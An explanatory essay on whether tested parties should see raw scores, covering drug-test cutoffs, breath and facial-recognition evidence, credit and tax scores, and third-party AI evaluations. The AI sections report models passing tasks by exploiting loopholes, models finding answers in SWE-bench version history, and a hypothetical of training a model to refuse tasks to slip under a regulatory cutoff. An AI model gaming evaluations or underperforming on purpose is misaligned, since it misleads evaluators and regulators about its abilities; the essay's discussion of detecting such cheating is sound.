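# Whether a Tested Party Should See Its Raw Score: Drug Tests, Forensic Tests and Third-Party AI Evaluations

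## What a raw score says that a pass or fail does not

Many tests measure a quantity but report only a category. A laboratory measures the concentration of a drug residue in urine and reports "positive". Forensic software computes how similar two fingerprints are, and an examiner reports a match. A third-party evaluator counts the tasks that an AI company's model completes and publishes a grade. The number is the *raw score*, the label is the *categorical result*, and the value at which the label changes is the *cutoff* (anti-doping rules call some cutoffs decision limits). The *tested party* is the person or organisation that bears the consequences of the result, such as an employee, a defendant, an athlete or the developer of an AI model.

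Lawmakers and testing bodies differ on whether a tested party that contests a categorical result has a right to see the raw score behind it. Some give the score, some give only the category, and some give the score under conditions.

### From sample to label

A test of this kind begins with a sample, such as a cup of urine or a set of tasks. A procedure turns the sample into a number, and the tester compares that number with a cutoff to assign a label, such as pass or fail. Every number on the same side of the cutoff gets the same label.

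People choose the cutoff in advance, often to avoid a particular mistake. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which oversees drug testing of US federal employees, sets the confirmatory cutoff for morphine in urine at 4,000 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). Poppy seeds contain traces of morphine, and SAMHSA's *2024 Medical Review Officer (MRO) Case Studies* (2024) explains that this cutoff is above the concentrations that poppy seed foods produce. A reading of 3,900 ng/mL therefore counts as negative, even though the urine contains morphine.

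### Two positive urine tests

The federal test for cannabis has two stages. The first is an immunoassay, a chemical test that reacts to many cannabis compounds at once, with a cutoff of 50 ng/mL. A specimen that reaches 50 goes on to mass spectrometry, which measures only THCA, a compound the body makes as it breaks down THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. The cutoff at this stage is 15 ng/mL. The two cutoffs are closer than they look because THCA accounts for about 30% of the immunoassay's response, according to SAMHSA's *Medical Review Officer Guidance Manual for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2024), and 30% of 50 is 15. SAMHSA's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026) left both cutoffs unchanged in March 2026. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) applies the same cutoffs to the workers it regulates. Under its rule, the laboratory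 must report a second-stage result below 15 as "negative" and a result of 15 or above as "confirmed positive".

Suppose two employees both exceed 50 ng/mL at the first stage, then test at 16 and 400 ng/mL at the second. Both are positive, but one result is 1 ng/mL over the 15 ng/mL cutoff and the other is almost 27 times the cutoff. A spread this wide is realistic, as SAMHSA's teaching cases include cannabis positives at 30 and 420 ng/mL.

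A raw score helps the tested party judge whether measurement error could have changed the result. Every measurement has some *measurement uncertainty*, a range within which the true value plausibly lies. If the laboratory's method were accurate to within 10% (an invented figure), the first employee's true value would lie between 14.4 and 17.6. Part of that range would count as a negative result, so ordinary measurement error could have produced the positive. The second employee's true value would lie between 360 and 440, which is too high for such an error to explain the positive.

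In the federal programme, a retest can confirm that a substance is present without showing that its concentration reached the cutoff. The collector divides the urine between two bottles, and if the employee challenges the result, a second laboratory can test the other bottle. SAMHSA instructs that laboratory not to apply the 15 ng/mL cutoff, but to report the result as reconfirmed if it finds THCA at or above the lowest level its own method can reliably identify. A second reading of 13 would therefore reconfirm the result of the employee who read 16, provided the laboratory can reliably identify THCA at that level.

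The number also gives some indication of how much cannabis a person has used. According to *Assessing Cannabis Use in People with Psychosis*, a urine concentration gives a reasonable estimate of total exposure if the laboratory corrects it for creatinine, a waste product whose concentration indicates how dilute the urine is. Without the correction, the number is harder to interpret. *Analysis of Cannabinoids in Biological Specimens* notes that frequency of use, the timing of the sample, body fat and dilution all affect whether a laboratory finds cannabis residues in urine. If the same residue is spread through twice as much water, a specimen that would have read 28 reads 14, which is a negative.

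Neither reading shows when the person used cannabis. According to SAMHSA, an infrequent user may test positive on the first stage for one to five days, and a chronic user for longer, because THC stored in fat returns slowly to the blood. *Assessing Cannabis Use in People with Psychosis* puts the longest detection window for heavy users at weeks to months. A reading of 16 could come from an occasional user a day or two after smoking, or from a daily user who stopped weeks ago. *Drug‐facilitated crime*, a review of forensic findings from 2019 to 2023, states that nobody can work out the time of last use from the concentration of THC or its residues in blood or urine.

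The number does not show impairment either. THCA has no psychoactive effect, and it persists for days, while SAMHSA estimates that the high from smoking lasts two to four hours and the loss of functional ability at least four to eight. Measuring THC itself in blood does not solve the problem. In the driving-simulator study *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes*, almost a quarter of regular users were over a legal limit of 2 ng/mL when the study began, probably several days after they had last used cannabis. Participants over the legal limits drove much like those under them. Lockridge (2026), in *Marijuana and Trucking’s Drug-Testing Dilemma*, points out that blood alcohol has a predictable relationship with driving impairment that THC lacks. A raw score therefore adds more in some tests than in others. A drunk driver's blood alcohol level is evidence of how drunk the driver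 was, while the employee's 400 ng/mL is evidence of very little beyond substantial exposure at some point.

A pass or fail label has limits that a raw score does not remove. SAMHSA's *Drug Testing Resources* reminds employers that a negative result does not mean a person has never used drugs.

### A model that passes 83 of 100 tasks

In an AI evaluation, the uncertainty has a different source, which is the choice of tasks. Suppose a model passes 83 of 100 tasks. That count may be exact, but the evaluator wants to know how the model would do on all tasks of that kind, and another 100 would probably have given a different score.

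A 95% confidence interval measures this doubt. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true pass rate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's industry department, uses this score as its example and gives an interval of 74% to 89%.

The textbook calculation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true rate:

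√(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

In a normal distribution 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. That is 7.4 points here, which gives an interval from 75.6% to 90.4%. This is close to ISED's figure but not the same. The shortcut computes the standard error as if the true rate were exactly 83%, which is the thing nobody knows. The Wilson method, which does reproduce ISED's numbers, tries every possible true rate *p* and keeps those that could plausibly have produced a score of 83:

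|0.83 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 100)

Solving for *p* gives

(0.8492 ± 0.0761) / 1.0384, or 74.5% to 89.1%

If the true rate were 74.5%, the lower end of the interval, the standard error would be about 4.36 points. About 95% of scores would then fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 8.5 points, of 74.5, which puts 83 at the top of that range. The interval extends further below 83 than above it because scores vary more when the true rate is closer to 50%.

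If the evaluator sets a cutoff at 80% and reports only "pass" or "fail", the model passes with its score of 83. But the interval runs from well below 80% to well above it, so the model's true rate could be on either side of the cutoff. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would score 83 or better about 27% of the time, and one with a true rate of 78%, which should fail, would pass more than one time in three. With 100 tasks and this method, any score from 73 to 87 gives an interval that includes 80%. The evaluator would need roughly 680 tasks for the interval around an 83% score to lie entirely above the cutoff. A developer who sees only the result cannot tell a pass at 83 from a pass at 99, or a fail at 79 from a fail at 40.

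The interval covers only the chance variation from which tasks were drawn. It is valid only if the tasks are a fair and independent sample of their kind and the marking is right. Evaluators often use a second AI model to mark answers. ISED warns that such a model can make systematic mistakes that push the score in one direction, and adding more tasks would not fix those mistakes.

Labels in actual use can be more complicated than a line at 80%. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, grades chatbots on a five-point safety scale called AILuminate. The raw score is the share of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's standard. For most grades, the cutoffs are multiples of the share for a reference system:

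| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |

MLCommons explains that the reference combines the two best performers among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference broke the standard in 2% of its responses, "Good" would cover everything from 1% to 3%. If a better reference later broke it in only 1%, a model at 2.9% would fall from "Good" to "Fair" even though its answers had not changed. A developer therefore needs the reference's score as well as its own to know what the grade means.

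### What a tester can disclose

"Disclosing the result" can mean at least five things, and disputes about disclosure become confused when the two sides mean different things by it. The uncertainty figures in the urine column are again invented.

| Level of disclosure | Urine test for cannabis | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Positive" | "Pass" |
| Aggregate score | 16 ng/mL | 83% |
| Score with its uncertainty and cutoff | 16 ng/mL, give or take 1.6; cutoff 15 | 83%, interval 74% to 89%; cutoff 80% |
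| Item-level results or data package | Instrument output, calibration, quality controls, custody records | Pass or fail on each of the 100 tasks |
| Test items and method | The laboratory's full procedure | The tasks, the answer key and the grading code |

An aggregate score summarises performance over all the items of a test. The term fits a urine test only loosely, because the laboratory reports one concentration per drug and has no items to add up. The nearest thing to item-level results is the *data package*, the laboratory's records behind a result. According to SAMHSA, the data package in the federal programme contains the test data for the specimen and for all the calibrators and controls, the custody records showing who handled the specimen, and the résumés of the responsible staff. A calibrator is a sample of known concentration, and the laboratory must run at least one at the confirmatory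 cutoff. An expert with the data package can check how the instrument performed at the 15 ng/mL cutoff, which matters a good deal to someone whose result was 16. Item-level results allow a similar check on an AI evaluation. If four of the 83 passes turn out to be marking errors, the score falls to 79 and the label changes.

The levels do not always come in this order. The US government publishes its drug-test cutoffs for anyone to read, while an individual's concentration stays confidential. AI evaluators often do the reverse, publishing scores and guarding the tasks. ISED recommends that they keep back some of their test items, because a developer that trains its model on published items makes them useless as a test. How much to keep back is still under debate, though ISED thinks that only withholding a large proportion would reduce the risk substantially. Items that the evaluator keeps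 back for this reason form a *holdout set*. (Scores can also leak information about hidden items if a developer receives enough of them.)

### Recipients and disputes

Disclosing a raw score also means choosing who sees it. The tested party may want to see the score, or may want its own expert to see it. The decision-maker, such as an employer, court or regulator, may need it to decide, and the public may also have an interest. For AI evaluations, ISED similarly suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need detailed findings to fix their models.

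A raw score can reach one party in this chain but not the next. The federal urine-testing guidelines in the Federal Register (2023) require the laboratory to report the concentration behind every positive to a medical review officer, a physician who checks the result before the employing agency receives it. In the first of SAMHSA's case studies, the laboratory reports 30 ng/mL to the physician, who then reports "Positive for Marijuana Metabolite" without the figure. Separate rules govern who else may see the value and on what terms.

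A test is *contested* when the tested party disputes the result before someone who can change it or its consequences. The tested party may dispute the sample (the laboratory mixed up two bottles, or the evaluator ran an old version of the model), the number or the cutoff. Or they may accept all three and reject the conclusion. In SAMHSA's case, for example, the employee at 30 ng/mL says that he breathed in other people's smoke at a party two days earlier. Federal rules bar the physician from accepting that explanation, so the physician reports him as positive. This employee does not dispute the reading, whereas an employee at 16 ng/mL who suspects a measuring error would start by disputing it.

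## The case for giving the tested party its score

If the employees at 16 and 400 ng/mL are told only "positive", neither can tell whether measurement error might explain his result. The employee at 16 may accept a result he could have overturned, while the one at 400 may pay an expert to challenge a result that no plausible error explains.

The argument for disclosing the score starts from this problem:

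1. A party that suffers an adverse result may challenge it.
2. To succeed, the party must show that the tester made a mistake, or that the result is so close to the cutoff that ordinary measurement error could account for it.
3. The category shows neither.
4. A right to challenge the result without seeing the number is therefore partly empty.

A party without its score can still dispute the sample, the cutoff or the conclusion drawn from the result, so the right to challenge a result keeps some of its value. Step 2 also sets the bar too high for criminal trials, where a defendant needs only to raise a reasonable doubt. A score close to the cutoff may raise that doubt by itself, which makes the score more useful to defendants.

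A party that knows the cutoff can use its score to see how close the result was. The score seldom reveals a mistake by the tester, because an incorrect score looks the same as a correct one. To find a mistake, the party usually needs the data behind the score, and sometimes the method too. Anyone who accepts the argument for disclosing the score therefore has to decide whether to disclose these as well, and lawmakers have made different choices about how much to require.

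### Credit scores and examination scripts

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that turns down a consumer because of a credit report must disclose any "numerical credit score" it used. Congress added this requirement in 2010. The lender must also state the range of possible scores, the score's date and source, and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. A separate federal rule, Regulation B, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

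The consumer can also get a free copy of the credit report, which contains some of the data behind the score, and dispute errors in it. The Act does not entitle the consumer to see the scoring formula or the lender's cutoff, so someone refused at 640 may never learn whether 641 would have been enough. The Act protects individual consumers, so a company refused a loan because of its business credit rating has no equivalent right to see that rating.

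European Union data protection law entitles people to see the personal data that others hold about them. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional examination and asked for his script. The examining body refused, arguing that a script was not personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are both personal data. A candidate who sees both might discover that the examiners mixed up two scripts and marked him on someone else's answers. Candidates have no right to correct their wrong answers, however, and the right of access does not cover the examination questions.

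The same court ruled on disclosure of the scoring method in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and CK wanted to know how the firm had reached its assessment. The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough because an ordinary person could not understand it. It suggested that the firm might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which comes close to telling customers how near they were to the cutoff. If a firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

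Both EU rights belong to living individuals, so a company cannot use them to obtain test results about its product. The right to an explanation in *CK* is even narrower because it covers only automated decisions, not those in which a person exercises real judgment.

### Criminal trials

In US federal prosecutions, Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a defendant inspect the "results or reports" of any scientific test that the government holds, if the government plans to use them at trial or they are material to the defence. If a laboratory's report states a concentration, the defendant sees it. If the report gives only a conclusion, the defendant may have to rely on a broader clause that covers documents and data "material to preparing the defense". According to Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 16*, a defendant who obtains the government's test reports must in return, on request,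 show the government the results of any tests that the defence plans to use.

Until December 2022, Rule 16 required the government to provide only a "written summary" of what an expert would tell the jury. The amended rule, set out in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2022), requires "a complete statement of all opinions" and "the bases and reasons for them", early enough for the defendant to prepare a response. If an examiner's opinion that two fingerprints match rests on a similarity value, that value would ordinarily be one of the bases. But the duty covers only expert testimony that the government intends to present at trial, so it does not help a defendant whom the police used software to find and eyewitnesses then identified.

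Under the constitutional rule in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors in state and federal courts must disclose "evidence favorable to an accused" that is material to guilt or punishment, whether or not they plan to use it. This includes evidence that would undermine a prosecution witness. *Brady* gives no general right to a score, because a reading just over a cutoff might qualify but one at 27 times the cutoff would not. The prosecutor also makes the first decision about whether a score is favourable, and may not know what an expert could do with it.

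Willie Lynch's case shows how little *Brady* can help a defendant. Undercover officers in Florida bought crack cocaine from a man who called himself "Midnight", and a facial recognition search led them to Lynch. A jury convicted him and he received eight years (*Lynch v. State*, Florida District Court of Appeals, 2018). The software had given his photograph a confidence rating of one star. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) reports that officers did not tell him about the rating, although according to the ACLU his lawyer did question, before trial, the analyst who ran the search. The appeal court rejected his *Brady* claim because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the undisclosed material would have changed the verdict. That is hard to show for a defendant who has never had the chance to use the material.

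New Jersey's courts have gone further, and their breath-test case is the best example of how raw readings can be useful. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008) is the state supreme court's opinion on the Alcotest 7110, a machine that police used in most of the state's counties. The Alcotest takes two breath samples and measures each with infrared light and with an electrochemical cell. If the four readings are too far apart, it takes a third sample, which makes six readings. It then reports the lowest acceptable reading. However, the software had memory for only four readings in this calculation. When there were six, it corrupted the electrochemical reading from the second sample. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

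These invented readings show how the fault could matter:

| Breath sample | Infrared | Electrochemical |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.081 |

The first two samples differ too much, so the machine requires a third, which agrees with the second. The correct result is 0.079, just under New Jersey's limit of 0.08, but the faulty software would report 0.081.

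The Alcotest printed all six readings on its report, and the fault did not affect them, so a formula could recover the right figure. A driver who saw only the final figure could not have corrected it. The court ordered the state to recalculate every pending three-sample result. It also found that the machine had been accepting readings too far apart, and the printed values let the state check old reports against a stricter limit. Prosecutors benefited from the printed readings too. Hoens wrote that if the court had lacked confidence in the individual readings, it would have had to reject all the three-sample tests.

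The readings made the fault correctable, but they did not reveal it. The Alcotest had correctly measured solutions of known alcohol content. The fault came to light only after the court sent the case back so that the defendants could examine the source code, and it was the manufacturer's own expert who identified it. (The defence's expert alleged thousands of programming errors. The court concluded that, of the four main issues raised about the code, only this one could produce a wrong report.)

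The court also required prosecutors to give every defendant twelve "foundational documents", mostly calibration records and certificates for the test solutions. Drivers in New Jersey received the score and much of the data behind it, and their lawyers had a chance to take the manufacturer's training. The list does not include the source code. In a later drunk-driving case, *Robertson*, the defendant's expert asked for the machine's repair records, but a private contractor held them, and an appeal court ruled that the defendant had to subpoena the contractor himself.

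New Jersey has since adopted a newer model. The New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a judge to develop evidence on the model's reliability (*Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, 2025). That challenge ended when the defendant withdrew her motion, according to Hilton's (2026) *Interim Guidance Regarding Discovery Requests for Alcotest 9510 Cases*, a memo on how prosecutors should handle drivers' requests for documents in the meantime.

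#### When the defendant already has the score

Francisco Arteaga received his scores but could not evaluate them. New Jersey police suspected him of robbing a shop after New York's police department ran surveillance images through facial recognition software and returned his photograph as a "possible match". The prosecution gave him the top ten candidates for each image, ranked, with their confidence scores. It did not give him the eleven other items he had asked for, including the software's error rates, its source code, the edits made to the images, and an explanation of whether the scores were percentages.

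The trial judge refused to order more disclosure, partly because the prosecution did not plan to present the software's output at trial. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The judges held that without the information, Arteaga would lack the "raw materials integral to the building of an effective defense". An unreliable search could have led the witnesses to be shown an innocent man's photograph and not the real robber's.

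The ruling did little for Arteaga himself. Prosecutors told the trial court they could not supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children (New Jersey Monitor, *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency*, 2024).

In June 2026 the state's supreme court narrowed the right. The police report in that case recorded "a positive match" for Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors had charged with murder. The software had ranked him eighth out of ten in one search and put five photographs of him in the first five places in the other. A lawyer who read only "positive match" would not have known either result. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief, explained that these systems measure similarity and do not "find a match". Police may set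 the threshold low so that the software always returns a full list.

In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that prosecutors must identify the software and disclose how the police used it, including the images they searched with, the candidates it returned and key measures of its performance. To obtain source code and other trade secrets, the defendant must first show a "particularized need". Miles's lawyer had admitted that he did not know whether the code would help.

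That admission illustrates what Cen, Ismael and Zheng, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call a "Catch-22". Courts want a defendant to explain why he needs the hidden material, and he often cannot do so without seeing it. A California court refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect, reasoning that the published descriptions of its method were enough. A New Jersey court ordered disclosure of the same program's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defence there could point to an audit of the code of a similar program, FST, which had found that FST discarded some of the less informative DNA locations. This choice was undocumented, could overstate the evidence of guilt, and could not have been discovered from the program's final number.

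In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a defendant's sentencing was fair even though he could not see how COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, calculated his score. He could see the score and check the personal information that went into it, and the court required written warnings about the program's limits. Cen and colleagues object that a defendant who sees only his own inputs and score cannot tell whether the score reflects his own history or the average behaviour of a group. The objection is a good one, because the defendant could correct a false entry in his record but had little way to show that the program had misjudged an accurate one.

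Defendants elsewhere may get less than this. Lesley describes a New York case in which prosecutors refused, on trade-secret grounds, to explain the facial recognition search behind a charge of stealing socks. A Michigan court rejected a request to find out whether police had used facial recognition at all, calling the request "too speculative". Idaho law, by contrast, lets defendants see the records of programs that assess them before trial, and does not allow trade-secret claims to block their requests.

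### Faults that an AI grade hides

None of these laws covers an AI developer that disputes a third party's grade of its model, although the EU has a separate procedure for AI models. The argument from effective challenge still applies to developers, because evaluation scores can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several of these reasons. Some tasks are broken, for example because a necessary file is missing or the marking scheme requires a detail that the instructions omit. Some models refuse a task because of their safety training, and the evaluator records a failure although the model could have done the work. A model working on a long task also depends on its *harness*, the surrounding software that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. If the harness drops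 important information halfway through, a capable model may fail. A small computing budget can lower scores too. When the UK AI Security Institute gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on a set of simulated cyberattacks, their performance improved by up to 59%.

Scores can be too high as well. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting loopholes, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If a regulator treated the ability to complete long tasks as a sign of danger, OpenAI would have had good reason to contest the first figure.

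OpenAI's list is useful for checking what a developer could learn at each level of disclosure, though OpenAI has an interest in explanations for low scores. For example, suppose a model passes 74 of 100 tasks when the cutoff is 80%, and ten of its 26 failures were on tasks that no model could have completed because a file was missing. Without those ten tasks, the model scores 74 out of 90, or 82%, and passes.

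The developer learns nothing about the missing files from the grade "fail". The raw score of 74% helps a little, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, which includes the cutoff, so the developer can argue that the result is inconclusive. But the developer still has no reason to suspect the tasks. Item-level results would show which tasks the model failed, and the developer might notice that ten of them were of the same kind. To confirm the fault, the developer would need the transcripts, which record each step the model took and would show it searching for a file that was not there. The developer could also easily spot a refusal in a transcript, but could not detect one from the grade.

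The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends sharing these records. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* uses SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, as its main example. The benchmark's designers had left the project's version history in place, and some models could find the official fix there. Because SWE-bench hosts the records of past submissions, outsiders could check how much this loophole had affected the leaderboard.

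CAISI's advice to evaluators is a recommendation and creates no rights. It also covers outside reviewers in general, so a developer has no better claim than a rival or an academic. CAISI accepts that evaluators sometimes need to keep tasks secret. It suggests that they share transcripts for a representative part of the test and hold back the rest, or at least describe their setup and how they checked the results. For the model with ten broken tasks, a partial release would help only if it included enough of those tasks for the developer to see the pattern.

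### Would a retest be enough?

A tester that prefers to report only the category can reasonably reply that, if someone independent repeats the test, the tested party can find out whether the first result was wrong without seeing its score.

A retest fixes some mistakes better than disclosing the score does. When a laboratory has swapped two people's samples, the score looks normal, and only a new test on the right sample will reveal the swap. A retest also protects against bad luck. A model that would pass 82% of all possible tasks should clear an 80% cutoff, but it fails about one time in four on a random set of 100 tasks. It would fail on two separate sets only about one time in sixteen.

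Bad luck can also make a model fail one test and then pass the next, and the parties can't tell from the two labels which result to believe. With the scores, they can combine the tests. If the model passed 78 of 100 tasks the first time and 84 of 100 the second, its overall rate is 162 out of 200, or 81%. That is still too close to the cutoff to be conclusive, but the parties can see how close the case is and work out how much more testing they would need.

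A retest is least useful when the method is faulty. Another Alcotest with the same software could have made the same mistake whenever a driver gave three samples. A second evaluator who ran the same broken tasks would fail the same model again. In both cases, repeating the test would make the wrong result look more reliable.

A retest may also check something different from the original test. The federal drug retest does not apply the cutoff, so it cannot clear an employee whose true reading was 14. In Arteaga's case, the police had in effect run the test twice. New Jersey's intelligence centre searched with one image and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to New York, where an analyst chose a different image, searched a different database and got Arteaga as a possible match. The two results are consistent if his photograph was only in New York's database, but "no match" and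 "possible match" do not show whether it was.

AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they try to reproduce each other's results. CAISI had been running the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and the documentation did not make clear which was correct. CAISI noticed the difference only by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

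## The case for giving only a category

Testers that withhold the score usually have one of three reasons. A score can show people how to avoid detection, disclosing it can spoil a test that the tester needs to reuse, and people may read more into a number than it supports.

### The tax audit score

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, uses a computer-generated number called a DIF score to help choose which tax returns to audit. A 2006 IRS manual explains that the computer scores separate items on each return and adds up the scores, and that a higher total means an audit is more likely to be worthwhile. Staff then screen the highest-scoring returns by hand. Taxpayers may learn that the IRS is auditing them, but not their score or the cutoff.

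Suppose that the cutoff is 500 and a return scores 540 (both numbers are invented). If travel expenses added more points than office expenses, a dishonest taxpayer who knew both numbers could relabel enough travel as office expenses next year to drop below the cutoff without paying more tax. A taxpayer who knows only that the IRS audited him cannot tell whether a small change would be enough.

Congress has protected this secrecy. Under section 6103(b)(2) of the tax code, reproduced in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, no law requires the IRS to disclose "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination", or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would "seriously impair" tax assessment, collection or enforcement.

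The leading example is the First Circuit's *Robert A. Gillin v. Internal Revenue Service* (1992). The IRS examined Gillin's 1985 return and concluded that he owed nothing more. He then asked for his records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the IRS eventually gave him the forms it had used to transfer his file, with only the DIF scores blacked out. The federal appeals court allowed this because "knowledge of the technique would enable an unscrupulous taxpayer to manipulate his return" and so make an audit less likely.

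That reasoning concerns the formula, but the IRS had withheld Gillin's own scores. A single total reveals little about how the formula weights each item, although someone who collected many totals could learn more. The court did not discuss this difference and did not need to, because it had held earlier that year, in *Aronson v. IRS*, that judges in these cases check only whether a secrecy statute covers the records. *Gillin* therefore establishes that the IRS may withhold the score, but it is not evidence that releasing one would help anybody evade tax.

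The IRS applies the rule strictly. Taxpayers under audit can see most of their file, but the IRS's *4.2.5 Disclosure of Official Information* (2025), a chapter of its staff manual, instructs examiners to withhold any DIF entry, "including zero or a blank space". A blank might show that the computer had not picked the return. In legal advice from the IRS (2019), a lawyer wrote that the agency can also withhold the score from an opponent in litigation. The IRS now also uses AI to select audits, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Money reports that one tool gives each return a "risk score" before a human reviews it. The statute's wording seems broad enough to cover that score too.

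This secrecy does an honest taxpayer little harm, because the score only helps decide whom to audit. If the audit ends in a bill, he can dispute it with his receipts and the rest of the file, and the score would not show what he owed. A drug concentration, by contrast, is the evidence against the employee.

The evasion argument is strongest when the tested party will face the test again and can change its score without changing what the tester cares about. Both are often true of AI developers. Suppose a regulator restricts any model that passes at least 80 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model passes 83. A developer that knows the score knows that four fewer passes would avoid the restriction. It could train the model to refuse a few kinds of task while leaving the underlying skill intact. This would be *retraining against a score*, which means changing a model to improve its score on a particular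 test, whether or not the property tested has improved. A developer told only "restricted" would not know whether it had to lose four passes or twenty, although it could keep resubmitting the model until the label changed.

### An aptitude test that the company wanted to reuse

The Detroit Edison Company, a Michigan electric utility, used aptitude tests to choose workers to maintain the instruments in its power plants. It rated applicants who scored 10.3 or more "acceptable" and all others "not recommended". In 1971 ten employees at its Monroe plant applied for six of these jobs. All ten scored below 10.3, and the company filled the jobs with people from outside their bargaining unit. Their union filed a grievance, arguing that the testing was unfair and that the company had breached their contract by passing over senior employees.

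The union asked for the test questions, the applicants' answer sheets and their scores with names attached. The company refused, but it gave the union studies of how well the test predicted job performance, 146 sample questions, an explanation of the scoring, and the raw scores without names. It also offered to show the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice, and to release the named score of any employee who consented. The union declined both offers. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, then ordered the company to give the union all the material it had requested directly, but barred the union from copying the tests or showing them to employees who might take them.

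The company objected that an aptitude test, which measures how well someone could learn a job, works only if applicants have not prepared for the questions. Anyone who had seen them would score higher without more aptitude. The company would then have to find new questions and show again that they predicted good work, which its lawyer said would take years.

In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court sided with the company on all three items. FindLaw has the opinions, which give different reasons for protecting the test and the scores:

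| What the union wanted | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and answer sheets | The company need not give them directly to the union (5–4) | The Board's conditions did not protect the test well enough |
| Scores with names | The company may require each employee's consent (6–3) | Employees' privacy, and the small burden of asking them |

Justice Stewart wrote that the Board's restrictions were only as effective as the penalties for breaking them. The union had not been a party to the court case that enforced the order, so a court might have been unable to punish it for a leak. On the named scores, the company had evidence that coworkers had harassed some low scorers, who then left. Justice White, dissenting, thought the union had little reason to leak the test and would have damaged its relationship with the company by doing so. He also pointed out that the union might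 be unable to detect bias in the results if some employees refused consent.

When the case returned to the Sixth Circuit, the court refused to enforce the parts of the order that required the tests to be delivered directly and the scores to be disclosed unconditionally. Disclosure through a psychologist or with consent remained possible.

The decision gives good support for keeping questions secret but little for hiding scores from the people who earned them, since the employees could have released their own. At the oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the company's lawyer, John McGuinn, complained that the union could print the scores with employees' names in a newspaper. A justice asked whether that would compromise the test. McGuinn conceded that it would not, and instead cited federal guidelines that called for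 the scores to be kept secure.

The argument for secret questions is at least as strong in AI, where a developer can train a model on the questions. Developers and evaluators are working on technical ways to prevent this. In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator could not see the weights of Google's Gemini model. An evaluator can keep its questions secret this way and still report a score, although repeated scores may reveal something about the questions.

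### Numbers that look more exact than they are

McGuinn also told the U.S. Supreme Court that people would misread the scores. They would compare someone who scored 12.5 with someone who scored 12.3, he argued, even though the test was meant only to separate acceptable applicants from the rest. He cited a professional standard under which psychologists should report scores only to people qualified to interpret them.

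At Detroit Edison such a comparison could have decided who got a promotion. The union's contract gave promotions to the most senior employee unless the candidates' abilities were "significantly different". A junior employee who scored 12.5 might have claimed to be better than a senior one who scored 12.3, although a gap that small is poor evidence of better work. If the company reported only "acceptable" for both, the senior employee would get the promotion. A similar dispute had already arisen under the company's older scale, which had two passing labels. The company promoted a junior employee rated "recommended" over a senior one rated "acceptable", and the senior employee filed a grievance and won.

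AI scores invite the same mistake. If one model passes 85 of 100 tasks and another passes 83 of a separate 100, a league table will put the first model on top. But the standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

so a two-point lead is well within the range of chance. Two labels of "pass" would not suggest a ranking that the data cannot support.

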